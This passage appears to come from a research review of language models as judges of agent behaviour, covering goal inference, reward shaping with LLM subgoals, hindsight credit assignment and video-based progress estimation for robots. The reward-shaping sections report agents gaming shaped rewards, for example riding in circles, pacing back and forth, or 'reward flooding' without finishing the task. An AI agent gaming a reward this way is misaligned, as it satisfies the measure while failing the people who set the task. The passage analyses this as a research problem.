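The reviewer also counted errors in the models' reasoning. GPT-4o made 9 over the 50 steps and Llama3-8B made 104. Llama3-8B often ignored minus signs. In one answer it read a position of −0.5729 as 0.5729, which would put the car past the goal instead of at the bottom of the valley. Sign errors like this rarely affected the final decision much, so a correct verdict can come with a faulty explanation. Most of GPT-4o's errors were about when to switch direction, which the trained agent sometimes got wrong too.

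### The assumption of rationality

If models do expect ideal behaviour, they will be worse at predicting agents that make mistakes. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found stronger evidence of this with human decisions. They used 9,831 choices between gambles, each made by at least 15 people. A choice might be between $5 for certain and a 60 per cent chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so someone who maximises expected value always takes it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

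Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what people would choose. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value when it reasoned in writing first, and 0.28 when it didn't. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the choices that maximise expected value, and 0.61 with the predictions GPT-4o made after written reasoning. Reasoning in writing therefore seems to bring out an assumption that people choose rationally. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

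They also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The model saw which of several sets of objects a person had picked and inferred how much the person liked each object. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. People, too, interpret others' choices as more rational than they are, so the correlation shows that the model interprets behaviour as people do, but both could be wrong.

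Expecting ideal behaviour may still help a judge, because it provides a standard to compare the agent's actions with. But the ideal has to suit the task. In MountainCar, the models treated overshooting as a problem because they relied on a false standard of good driving, and a judge using the same standard would mark down the agent's best moves.

### Inferring a goal from actions

Lu and colleagues told their models the agent's goal, but in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) had models infer it from the agent's actions. They used four planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. The model received the rules, the starting position, a list of possible goals (14 or 15 on average) and some of the agent's actions in order. It scored each goal, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if the true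 goal had the highest score or tied for it.

They compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions an agent must take to reach a given goal. The method scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that appear in the record, so a goal with three of its four landmarks (0.75) ranks as more likely than one with two of five (0.4). The table shows how often each method found the true goal, in per cent.

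| Share of actions shown | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 47 | 67 | 45 |
| 30% | 32 | 37 | 69 | 59 |
| 50% | 36 | 45 | 77 | 69 |
| 70% | 38 | 55 | 86 | 87 |
| 100% | 45 | 79 | 97 | 99 |

GPT-4o did no better with the whole run than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge about which goals are likely rather than on the evidence. GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, did use the evidence.

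GPT-OSS-20B's lead at 10 per cent of the run is less impressive because, with so little to go on, it named an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, while the landmark method named 1.3. Naming 4.9 goals at random would include the true one about a third of the time. Precision, which accounts for the number of goals named, was 39 per cent for the landmark method at this point and 28 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. With the full run, GPT-OSS-20B named fewer goals and its precision rose to 94 per cent, slightly above the landmark method's 89 per cent.

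The models' ranking, with the small open model GPT-OSS-20B ahead of GPT-5.4, probably reflects how much each one reasoned. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so any reasoning before scoring had to be private. GPT-OSS-20B produced between about 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. Length alone wasn't enough, since Qwen3.5-9B produced even more tokens but often returned no answer and found the true goal only 25 per cent of the time with the full run.

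The explanations were not always a guide to the scores. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, although several did. GPT-5.4 reasoned more carefully but sometimes mistook a completed run for an unfinished one, and in one problem it worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks even though it had been given every action. A judge that made the same mistake would evaluate the wrong end state and could mark a successful run as a failure.

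### Inferring a policy as a program

An agent's behaviour may not serve any clear goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, therefore had an LLM write short Python programs that might explain an agent's moves, without assuming that the agent was maximising a reward. Their method, ROTE, gives each program a weight according to how well it fits the record:

p(program | record) ∝ p(program) · ∏ᵢ p(actionᵢ | observationᵢ, program)

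ROTE allows for occasional mismatches between a program's predictions and the agent's moves. In a grid world with six possible actions, it might assign a probability of 0.9 to the action a program predicts and 0.02 to each of the other five. If one program matches nine of ten moves and another matches seven, the moves are about 2,000 times as likely under the first, because each of its two extra matches contributes a factor of 0.9/0.02, or 45. ROTE then runs the most likely programs to predict what the agent will do next.

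The researchers tested ROTE on ten scripted agents, which did things like patrol a wall or collect blue blocks, and on people playing the same roles. It predicted moves better than an LLM asked directly, a neural network trained to imitate the agents, and a method that infers beliefs and goals. It also predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did. People were better at predicting purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, while ROTE was better at predicting repetitive movements.

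Jha and colleagues measured how often each agent repeated an action or returned to an earlier position, and whether ROTE did better on the more repetitive agents. The same check would have helped in the MountainCar study. The correlation with repeated actions was 0.064, so they explain almost none of ROTE's success. The correlation with repeated positions was 0.303, which Jha and colleagues also call extremely low, though it suggests that agents that returned to earlier positions more often were somewhat easier to predict.

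A program of this kind could help a judge by describing what the agent does in a form that someone can run and check. It doesn't show whether the behaviour is good, because a program such as "patrol the wall clockwise" describes both a guard doing its job and a delivery robot that is stuck.

### Removing the meaning

The random-token control on abstract sequences showed how much pattern reasoning survived when the symbols lost their meaning. The closest test in Lu and colleagues' study removed the task description from the prompts but kept the same states, actions and rewards. The models' scores fell significantly on most of the questions for both MountainCar and Acrobot, so the models had evidently been relying on what they knew about cars and hills as well as on the numbers. However, deleting a description, unlike swapping in random tokens, removes facts as well as meaning.

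Even bare labels carried some meaning. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B sometimes treated action 0 as "no acceleration", although the prompt defined it as accelerating left.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) came closer to removing meaning entirely in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, where they turned the decisions of laboratory animals into sequences of tokens. In one experiment, mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel towards it for a drop of water. Given more than 1,000 past trials, an LLM predicted a mouse's choices with 86.2 per cent accuracy. A model that neuroscientists had designed for this task averaged 82.2 per cent, and a simpler standard model scored about three points below that.

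The LLM was much worse at predicting rats that were still learning. These rats had no image to guide them and chose between two sides whose chances of a reward kept drifting. More history barely improved the LLM's predictions, and a specialised model did far better. An agent in training also keeps changing its policy, so its runs may be hard to predict for the same reason.

Dai and colleagues also used artificial sequences in which a hidden state changes at random and sets the odds of each visible symbol. The LLMs' accuracy generally rose with more context. It came close to the best possible score when the process was fairly predictable and earlier states soon stopped affecting later ones. How the LLMs do this is still an open question, according to a follow-up paper, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026).

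*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result with rock-paper-scissors. Models read between 100 and 1,000 rounds and picked each player's strategy from a list of 19. Sixteen strategies ignored the opponent, and three reacted to the opponent's last move, for example by copying it. The seven model set-ups, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, did no better with more rounds and often did worse.

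The records contained plenty of evidence for identifying a player's strategy. A simple program did so correctly every time by calculating how probable each strategy made the observed moves. For example, if a player copies the opponent ten times in a row, those moves have a probability near 1 under the copying strategy and 1 in 59,049 under random play.

When the models were given the true history and had to predict only the next move, GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, was right 82.5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 93.3 per cent with reasoning and 52.5 per cent without. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues replaced the game with sequences of the letters A, B and C. The models could often use the context when each letter depended on the previous one, two or four letters. When it depended on the previous eight, most did much worse, even if the prompt included the rule.

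These two studies differ on whether a longer record helps, perhaps partly because they obtained the models' answers in different ways. Dai and colleagues compared a model's probabilities for the next symbol with the true probabilities. Wang and colleagues asked chat models to name a strategy or write out a continuation. A model may therefore follow a pattern well enough to predict the next step but still fail to say what the pattern is. Judges normally have to put their verdicts into words, so Wang and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to how well they would perform.

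Neither study tested whether a move was good. Gusmão and colleagues note that LLMs get worse at planning when names are obscured, and they left a version of their goal test with scrambled names for future work. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) examined the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1 on planning problems with obscured names. It suggests that the model may understand the obscured problems much as it does the originals but becomes unstable when it makes its final decisions.

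A scrambled test of judgement would also need to leave the model some way to tell good moves from bad ones. In MountainCar, for example, the reward is −1 on every step, whether the agent is driving well or badly. If the states and actions were renamed and the description removed, a model could still learn to predict the next action, but it could not tell from any single step whether the action had helped. It would need a stated goal, or several complete runs of different lengths to compare.

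## Crediting single actions in a key-and-door game

KeyRoom is a small game that, unlike MountainCar, gives the agent no reward until it has finished the task. The agent starts in a room with a key, which it must pick up to unlock a door and reach a goal in a second room. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and every other step earns 0.

An agent that begins by acting at random may never earn that point, and then it has nothing to learn from. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 3,000 attempts on DoorKey, a similar game on an 8 by 8 grid. By the end, they succeeded only 2.3 per cent of the time. An agent that succeeds by luck still faces the credit assignment problem.

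### Reward shaping

Reward shaping gives the agent extra reward along the way. If r is the game's own reward for a step, the agent learns from

r′ = r + F(s, a, s′)

where s is the state before the step, a is the action, s′ is the state after it and F is the extra reward.

Extra reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards a goal but not penalising it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four squares leading to a goal worth 100 points, with a penalty of 1 point per step. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 1 point. An agent that paces back and forth for long enough will therefore earn more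 than one that goes to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that rewarding changes in a progress score, as in the corridor example, avoids this. The score φ is called a potential, and the formula is

F(s, a, s′) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the four squares have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip loses 2 points overall, as it did without shaping. Over a whole run, the potentials in between cancel out, so the total bonus is the last state's potential minus the first's. This total is the same for every route from the start to the goal, so the best policies stay the same.

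If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the formula becomes γφ(s′) − φ(s). The value of every action in a state then shifts by the same amount, −φ(s), so the actions keep their ranking. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse policy look best unless the task meets further conditions.

A potential can count completed subgoals. In KeyRoom, it could be 0 at the start, 1 once the agent has the key and 2 once the door is unlocked. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because a mistake then lowers the agent's reward immediately. But finding a good potential usually takes a person who knows the task well.

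### Asking a language model to find and check subgoals

Pignatelli and colleagues proposed using an LLM instead, in a method called CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models). The LLM first splits the task into subgoals, such as picking up the key. It then checks whether the agent achieved one of them in a single transition. Each positive answer would earn the agent a bonus.

The prompt names the environment, MiniHack, which is a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, and gives the agent's task, which is to win. It defines some map symbols, such as "+" for a closed door and "(" for a useful item. It then includes the map before and after the action, and the LLM marks each subgoal true or false.

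This bonus is not potential-based and, according to the paper, is not guaranteed to preserve the best policies. In one sample answer, Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, made "Movement" a subgoal and marked it achieved because the agent had moved to another square. Like the bicycle that rode in circles, an agent could keep earning this bonus by moving back and forth.

Potential-based shaping would limit the damage. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026), the LLM gives each state a score between 0 and 1, and the agent's extra reward comes from the change in score. The LLM can be completely wrong about some states without changing which policies are best, although bad scores can slow learning.

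### The test on 256 transitions

Pignatelli and colleagues compared the LLMs' verdicts with a human annotator's on 256 transitions they collected from an agent acting at random. They balanced the set so that the agent picked up the key in about a third of the transitions, unlocked the door in another third and achieved nothing in the rest, which gave 171 transitions with an achievement and 85 without.

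The experiments varied whether the prompt supplied the two subgoals or the LLM had to invent its own, and whether the LLM saw the full game screen of 21 by 79 characters or a 9 by 9 crop centred on the agent.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it doesn't count the non-achievements that the judge correctly rejects. That matters here because two-thirds of the transitions are positive. A judge that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 171/256, or 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The paper lists a baseline of 0.33 for random guessing, which makes the models look much better.

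The table adds the always-yes judge and Cohen's kappa, calculated from the paper's counts. The main prompts showed the two maps without naming the action between them. "Action stated" refers to a follow-up test that named it.

| Judge | Prompt | Achievements found (of 171) | Non-achievements rejected (of 85) | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | 171 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Llama-3-70B | Own subgoals, full screen | 165 | 19 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
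| Llama-3-70B | Own subgoals, cropped | 159 | 33 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-70B | Own subgoals, full screen, action stated | 155 | 46 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| gemma-1.1-7b | Supplied subgoals, full screen | 105 | 75 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| gemma-1.1-7b | Supplied subgoals, cropped | 124 | 52 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Supplied subgoals, full screen, action stated | 132 | 69 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

In the main tests, the best F1 scores were 0.82 with the full screen and 0.83 with the cropped view, both from Llama-3-70B using its own subgoals. Always answering "yes" would score 0.80, barely lower. With the full screen, Llama-3-70B found 165 of the 171 achievements but also reported an achievement on 66 of the 85 transitions that had none. None of the models given the subgoals reached 0.80 in these tests.

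gemma-1.1-7b, a much smaller model, had a lower F1 with supplied subgoals and the full screen, but it was the better judge. It missed 66 achievements but rejected 75 of the 85 non-achievements, and its kappa was almost twice Llama-3-70B's. F1 also hides what happened when gemma-1.1-7b got the cropped view. Its F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.76, but it rejected 23 fewer non-achievements and its kappa fell. Pignatelli and colleagues conclude that cropping helps when the prompt supplies the subgoals. It did help some models, but for this one the gain came from saying "yes" more often.

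The counts don't support the paper's claim that Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B "come close to human performance" when they invent subgoals from the full screen. Llama-3-8B's F1 of 0.80 is no better than always answering "yes". The human score is 1.00 only because the annotator's answers were the reference, and the paper doesn't report how often a second person would have agreed with them.

The test's design may partly explain Llama-3-70B's false alarms. The model could choose its own subgoals, while the annotator's were about the key and the door. In one sample answer, it listed "Avoid obstacles" as a subgoal and marked it achieved because the agent hadn't hit a wall. That is a reasonable reading of the map, but the annotator would not have counted it. When the prompt supplied the subgoals, the model output "yes" 88 times instead of 231. It rejected 82 of the 85 non-achievements but identified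 only half of the achievements.

The cause of a false alarm makes little difference when training an agent, however, because the agent gets the bonus anyway. False alarms would also be much more common in real play, where most steps achieve no subgoal. Suppose 2 steps in 100 achieved one and the error rates stayed the same. Using its own subgoals and the full screen, Llama-3-70B would give a bonus on more than three-quarters of the other steps, and only about 1 in 40 of its bonuses would be deserved. For gemma-1.1-7b with supplied subgoals, about 1 in 10 would be deserved. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated bonuses of this kind can teach an agent to put off finishing.

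Stating the action helped Llama-3-70B when it invented its own subgoals. With the full screen, it rejected 46 non-achievements instead of 19 and still found 155 achievements. When subgoals were supplied, stating the action also helped Mixtral-8x7B, which rejected 69 non-achievements instead of 47 and reached a kappa of 0.55, the highest in the paper. But it made Llama-3-70B worse with supplied subgoals, where the model found 51 achievements instead of 85.

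Formatting also affected the results, as it had for the ARC grids in 2023. The main prompts put a space between neighbouring cells of the map. Without the spaces, Llama-3-70B found only 15 achievements on the full screen with supplied subgoals.

### Knowledge of the game

These results are weak evidence about pattern reasoning, because the LLM is given only one transition and there is no sequence in which to find a rule. The researchers specified that locked doors need a key, but when the LLM generates its own subgoals, it has to rely on prior knowledge that getting through the door is probably part of winning. The sample prompts also leave out that "@" is the player, which the LLM has to have learned from NetHack.

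Some of the answers also appeared in the game's on-screen messages. When the agent picked up the key in one sample transition, the game displayed "g - a key named The Master Key of Thievery". A model could recognise this achievement by reading the message, without comparing the maps. The paper doesn't report results with the messages removed or the symbols scrambled, so it is unclear how much the models relied on either.

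Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that CALM depends on what the LLM already knows and learns nothing new about the game as it assigns credit. It also needs the game in text form, unlike the methods in the next section, which estimate a robot's progress from video. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had to fit on a single graphics card, so current models would probably do better.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers didn't train an agent. They showed how often the LLMs agreed with a person, but not whether an agent would learn faster from the LLMs' verdicts.

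### Training agents on subgoal rewards

Other researchers have had some success training agents with rewards based on an LLM's subgoals. In *Words as Beacons* (2024), agents learned grid games this way, and even incorrect subgoals could speed up learning because the small rewards for reaching them taught the agents to follow the LLM's guidance. Agreement with a human annotator may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a subgoal is for training.

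*Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) compared two ways of splitting DoorKey into subgoals. Agents learned faster and scored higher with three subgoals (pick up the key, open the door, reach the goal) than with five, which added walking to the key and walking to the door. The LLMs in the KeyRoom test often proposed "going to" subgoals like the two extra ones.

Wang and colleagues had an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the reward function as a program instead of judging each step. An agent trained on the first version for 500 attempts, and the LLM then revised the program using the results and a list of common faults. After up to three such rounds, agents trained on the final version succeeded on the 8 by 8 DoorKey game 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent without reward shaping.

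Two of the most common faults were "reward flooding", in which the agent collects bonuses without finishing the task, and misreading the game's interface. An LLM's reward could also lower the agent's success rate. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the rate fell from 64 per cent without shaping to 38 per cent with a reward that the LLM wrote in one attempt. Revising the reward raised it only to 54 per cent.

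It is less clear how much the revisions themselves contributed. Wang and colleagues also tested three LLMs on two games, giving the first attempt the same detailed instructions as the revisions. Revising then made no statistically reliable difference in any of the six cases. Much of the gain on DoorKey may therefore have come from telling the LLM in advance what tends to go wrong.

### Checking credit against exact values

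In a small enough game, researchers can calculate how much credit each action deserves and compare an LLM's estimates with the calculated values. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) did this with a key-and-door game on a line. The key is at the left end and the door at the right, so the agent has to go left and then right.

The agent is itself an LLM. After a run, another LLM reads what happened following each state and writes advice for that state. The method adds the advice to the agent's prompt and measures how the probability of each action changes:

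credit(s, a) ∝ log [p(a | s, advice) / p(a | s)] + a constant for the state

Suppose the agent doesn't have the key and is equally likely to go left or right. If the advice raises the probability of "left" to 0.8, the logarithm is 0.47 for "left" and −0.92 for "right". "Left" therefore gets more credit, even though neither LLM has to produce a score.

The researchers compared this with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an action's credit by playing the game many times and averaging the results. The LLM method needed about a hundredth as many runs. The researchers then used it to train agents on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. These agents performed about as well as those trained with standard reinforcement learning, but needed much less experience.

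This is stronger evidence than agreement with an annotator, because the standard is the correct credit in the game. But the exact comparison covers only one very simple game, whose logic an LLM is likely to know already. The paper also proves that any change in the action probabilities matches the correct credit under some reward function. That function could differ from the game's, so the proof doesn't show that the advice is good.

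### Credit in hindsight

The judge in Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also works with probabilities. Their method, HCAPO, builds on GRPO, a common way of training LLMs. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average, but it gives every action in a run the same credit. HCAPO adds a second signal that differs from step to step, based on the ratio

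ρ = p(action | state, success) / p(action | state)

If knowing that the run succeeded makes an action more probable, ρ is above 1 and the action gets extra credit. HCAPO estimates the numerator by adding the successful outcome to the prompt and having the same LLM calculate how probable the action was. The LLM generates no text in this step, so it takes only about 8 per cent of the training time.

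The denominator is hard to estimate, so HCAPO replaces it with the average hindsight probability over the run. If a run's four actions have hindsight probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.75, so the third action gets a ratio of 0.4 and the others get 1.2.

With this shortcut, HCAPO may reward actions for being predictable as well as for being useful. An obvious action might have a probability of 0.95 whether or not the model knows the outcome. Its true ratio would then be 1, but HCAPO would give it a ratio above 1 in the example run. In his survey, Zhang raises the broader concern that knowing how a run ended doesn't separate a useful action from a lucky one.

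Even so, agents trained with HCAPO did much better than those trained with GRPO alone. The table gives the percentage success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, and in WebShop the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
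| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 91.4 | 73.8 |

HCAPO's agents also took fewer steps on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a version of HCAPO that spread credit over neighbouring steps succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time.

On these tasks, crediting individual steps clearly helped, but the comparison with GiGPO shows that little of the gain depends on an LLM judge. GiGPO also gives each step its own credit, but it does so without a judge, by finding runs that passed through the same state and comparing what happened after each action. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is about 1 point or less, well within the variation between training runs, and Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO results from an earlier paper rather than running those methods again.

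HCAPO also provides little information about failures. The ratio multiplies the run's reward, so if a failed run earns 0, every step in it gets a hindsight value of 0. A later section covers the different problem of finding the step that ruined a run.

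## Estimating a robot's progress from video frames

The LLM critic in the KeyRoom test read the game as text, but most robots have cameras instead. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model, an LLM that also takes images, to estimate from video what share of its task a robot had completed. This share is the "value" in the name of their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), which needs no training on robots.

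### How Generative Value Learning works

The software reduces a video to 30 frames. The prompt names the task, shows the first frame and gives its completion as 0 per cent. The other frames follow, with a note that they are in random order. For each frame, the model writes a short description and estimates completion from 0 to 100 per cent. The software then puts the estimates back into the video's original order.

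Suppose the task is to put a cup on a shelf and the video has five frames. The arm is at rest in frame 1, reaches for the cup in frame 2, grips it in frame 3, carries it in frame 4 and has placed it in frame 5. The model might see frame 1 followed by frames 4, 2, 5 and 3, and answer 70, 30, 100 and 20 for those last four. In the true order, its estimates are 0, 30, 20, 70 and 100. Its one mistake is rating the reach as further along than the grip.

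The first frame stays in place because many videos also make sense in reverse, and without a fixed start the model might not be able to infer the direction of time. All the frames go into one request so that the model can compare them and give consistent percentages.

### Value-Order Correlation

An expert's run should be closer to the goal in each frame than in the one before. Ma and colleagues therefore score the model by comparing the order of its percentages with the order of the frames. Their measure, Value-Order Correlation (VOC), is a rank correlation. For n frames with no tied percentages,

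VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a frame's position in time and the rank of its percentage. In the cup example, the percentages rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so two frames are out by one place each. The sum of squares is 2, and VOC is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A perfect order gives 1, a random order gives about 0 and a reversed order gives −1.

If the robot drops the cup after gripping it and the arm drifts back to where it started, a good judge might give the five frames 0, 20, 50, 10 and 5 per cent. These values rank 1, 4, 5, 3 and 2, so the squared differences between rank and frame number sum to 18, and VOC is 0.1. With a reliable model, a low score can therefore indicate that the run failed.

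### The rising-series shortcut

The method stops working without shuffling, even though shuffling seems to make the task harder. If the frames are in order, the model's progress estimates rise steadily whether the robot succeeds or fails. For the dropped cup, the estimates might be 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, which has a perfect VOC of 1. When Ma and colleagues plotted the scores of successful and failed runs, the two distributions were clearly different with shuffling but looked much the same without it.

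When the frames are in order, the model continues the obvious pattern instead of judging each frame. Once it has written 0, 25 and 50, the most likely next number is 75, whatever the fourth frame shows. In the marker-in-cup task of 2023, a similar pattern helped the model produce a better run, but a judge that extends such a pattern will report progress that never happened. Shuffling the frames prevents this because no simple series fits a random order, so the model has to base each estimate on what the frame shows.

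Ma and colleagues suggest another possible cause, which is that models trained on ordered videos learn to treat the order itself as a cue. Shuffling removes that cue too, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

They also checked whether the model used the task description by pairing every video with every description across 13 tasks. When the frames were shuffled, the correct description gave the highest VOC on nine tasks, and the model often refused to score frames that had nothing to do with the description. Without shuffling, VOC was high whatever the description.

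### Results and examples in the prompt

Most of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro. On RT-1, a large set of recordings in which people steered a robot through simple tasks, GVL had an average VOC of 0.74. On a subset of the same data, the average fell to −0.08, no better than chance, when the researchers sent the frames one at a time. The model evidently needs other frames for comparison.

A harder test used 250 household tasks for a robot with two arms, such as folding a dress or removing three gears from a board. The median VOC over 500 runs was only 0.12. The researchers then added to the prompt the shuffled frames of another run of the same task, labelled with their correct percentages. With this one example, the median rose to 0.37, and the share of runs with a positive score rose from just over 60 per cent to 90 per cent. The researchers tried up to five examples on 13 of the tasks,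 and the average kept improving.

This is in-context learning applied to judgement, and the examples didn't have to match the task exactly. A video of a person doing the same task helped, and so did a video of a robot doing a different task, though less. An unrelated example can still show the answer format and the general idea of progress, so some of the improvement probably has little to do with learning what progress in this task looks like.

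### Detecting success and training robots

The researchers classified a run as successful if its VOC was above 0.5. They tested this on six simulated two-armed tasks, with 1,000 runs of each, about half of them successful. GVL was right 71 per cent of the time with no example and 75 per cent with one. The same model was right 62 per cent of the time when asked directly whether the robot had succeeded, and 63 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. With half the runs successful, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.42, 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26.

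For direct questioning, the paper reports a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.73. These can't both be right if half the runs succeeded, because the model would have had to call more than 100 per cent of the runs successful. The two figures may have been swapped. Switching them gives an accuracy of about 60 per cent, which is close to the reported one, and fits the paper's remark that the model tended to answer "failure".

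The last experiment used the estimates to train a real robot. The training data contained only successful demonstrations, some clumsier than others. Training gave more weight to steps during which the estimated completion rose. This is close to reward shaping. The table shows successes out of ten trials, with partial credit on some tasks.

| Task | With GVL weights | Without | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
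| Put bowl in rack | 7 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Hand over banana | 7 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Close laptop | 9 | 6.5 | 0.59 |
| Open drawer | 4 | 6 | 0.09 |
| Remove gears | 4.67 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Hand over pen | 1.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Fold dress | 7 | 7 | 0.66 |

The weights helped on four tasks, hurt on two and made no difference on one. Over all 70 trials, the success rate was 57 per cent with them and 54 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The two tasks that got worse also had the two lowest VOC scores, and on both the overhead camera gave too little detail to see progress. A developer could use VOC to decide whether to trust the estimates on a given task, although seven tasks are too few to firmly support such a rule.

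### What an ordering score misses

VOC can be used to score either the model or the run, but scoring one requires assuming that the other is good. A low value therefore doesn't show whether the model or the run was bad.

Ma and colleagues used VOC to rank 50 collections of robot data by quality. RoboNet, much of which shows robots moving more or less at random, averaged −0.85. Random movement should give scores near 0, but an average of −0.85 means nearly every run scored close to −1. The paper elsewhere attributes a cluster of scores at exactly −1 to refusals and badly formatted answers, and these may explain much of RoboNet's result. With GPT-4o as the judge, RoboNet averaged 0.24.

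Poor camera views also lower the score. DROID, a large collection of household recordings, averaged −0.01. When the researchers looked at its low-scoring runs, they found many in which the camera missed the robot's motion or something blocked the view of the arm or the object. The robot may have done well in those runs. Repetitive tasks such as stirring or wiping are also a problem because frames from the beginning and end can look the same and have no single correct order.

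A failed run can also produce frames with a clear sequence, as when a robot carries the cup smoothly but stops just short of the shelf. VOC depends only on the order of the percentages, so estimates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 get the same score as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the simulated tasks, the VOC scores of failed runs were spread roughly evenly over the whole range. An even spread from −1 to 1 would put about a quarter of them above the 0.5 threshold.

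A reward model can also report progress when a robot is doing the wrong task. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos in which an arm picks up one of two objects. They paired each video with the correct instruction and with one that named the other object. Robometer, a reward model trained on robot videos, had a VOC of 0.98 with the correct instructions. With the wrong instructions, its progress estimate should have stayed flat, but it rose for an average of 76 per cent of each video.

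### Whether current models still need shuffling

Two years after GVL, several methods have gone back to showing frames in order. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the video up to a certain moment, along with a statement that it shows the robot completing the task, and measures the probability that the model's next word is "True". It repeats this for longer and longer stretches of the video. The model never has to write a number, which smaller models do badly. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's VOC on a collection of 33 datasets was 0.87, compared with 0.22 for GVL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL scored higher (0.57 compared with 0.43), possibly because Gemini's interface requires a chat format that interferes with TOPReward.

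A judge could get a high VOC on ordered frames just by raising its estimate with every frame. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for this shortcut by playing a successful run forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. A good judge's estimates should rise in the first half and fall in the second. Cycle-VOC is the average of two rank correlations, one between the first half's estimates and a rising order, and one between the second half's estimates and a falling order. A judge that always raises its estimate scores 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, so its Cycle-VOC is 0, although its ordinary VOC is perfect.

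The table shows some of the results. Failure timing is the average gap between the true start of an error and the point where the judge's score began its largest fall, as a percentage of the run, so lower is better. The last column covers runs with an error that the robot ignores, fixes, or fails to fix despite trying. It gives the percentage of these runs in which the score moved in the right direction at every stage.

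| Judge | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Failure timing | Errors and recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0.00 | 72 | 0 |
| Random numbers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32 | 17 |
| TOPReward, 32B model | 0.94 | 0.25 | 37 | 16 |
| RoboMeter | 0.86 | 0.89 | 30 | 25 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 25 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 36 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.93 | 0.89 | 35 | 28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 30 | 33 |

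TOPReward's score mostly kept rising while the video ran backwards. Chen and colleagues had reported that elapsed time alone did not explain their results. The Cycle-VOC of 0.25 confirms this, but it also shows that TOPReward's score depends on elapsed time much more than its VOC suggests. The result also helps separate the two explanations of the shortcut, because TOPReward scores each stretch of video separately and writes no numbers, so it has no series of its own to continue. Something about the ordered video, perhaps just its length, must be enough to raise the score.

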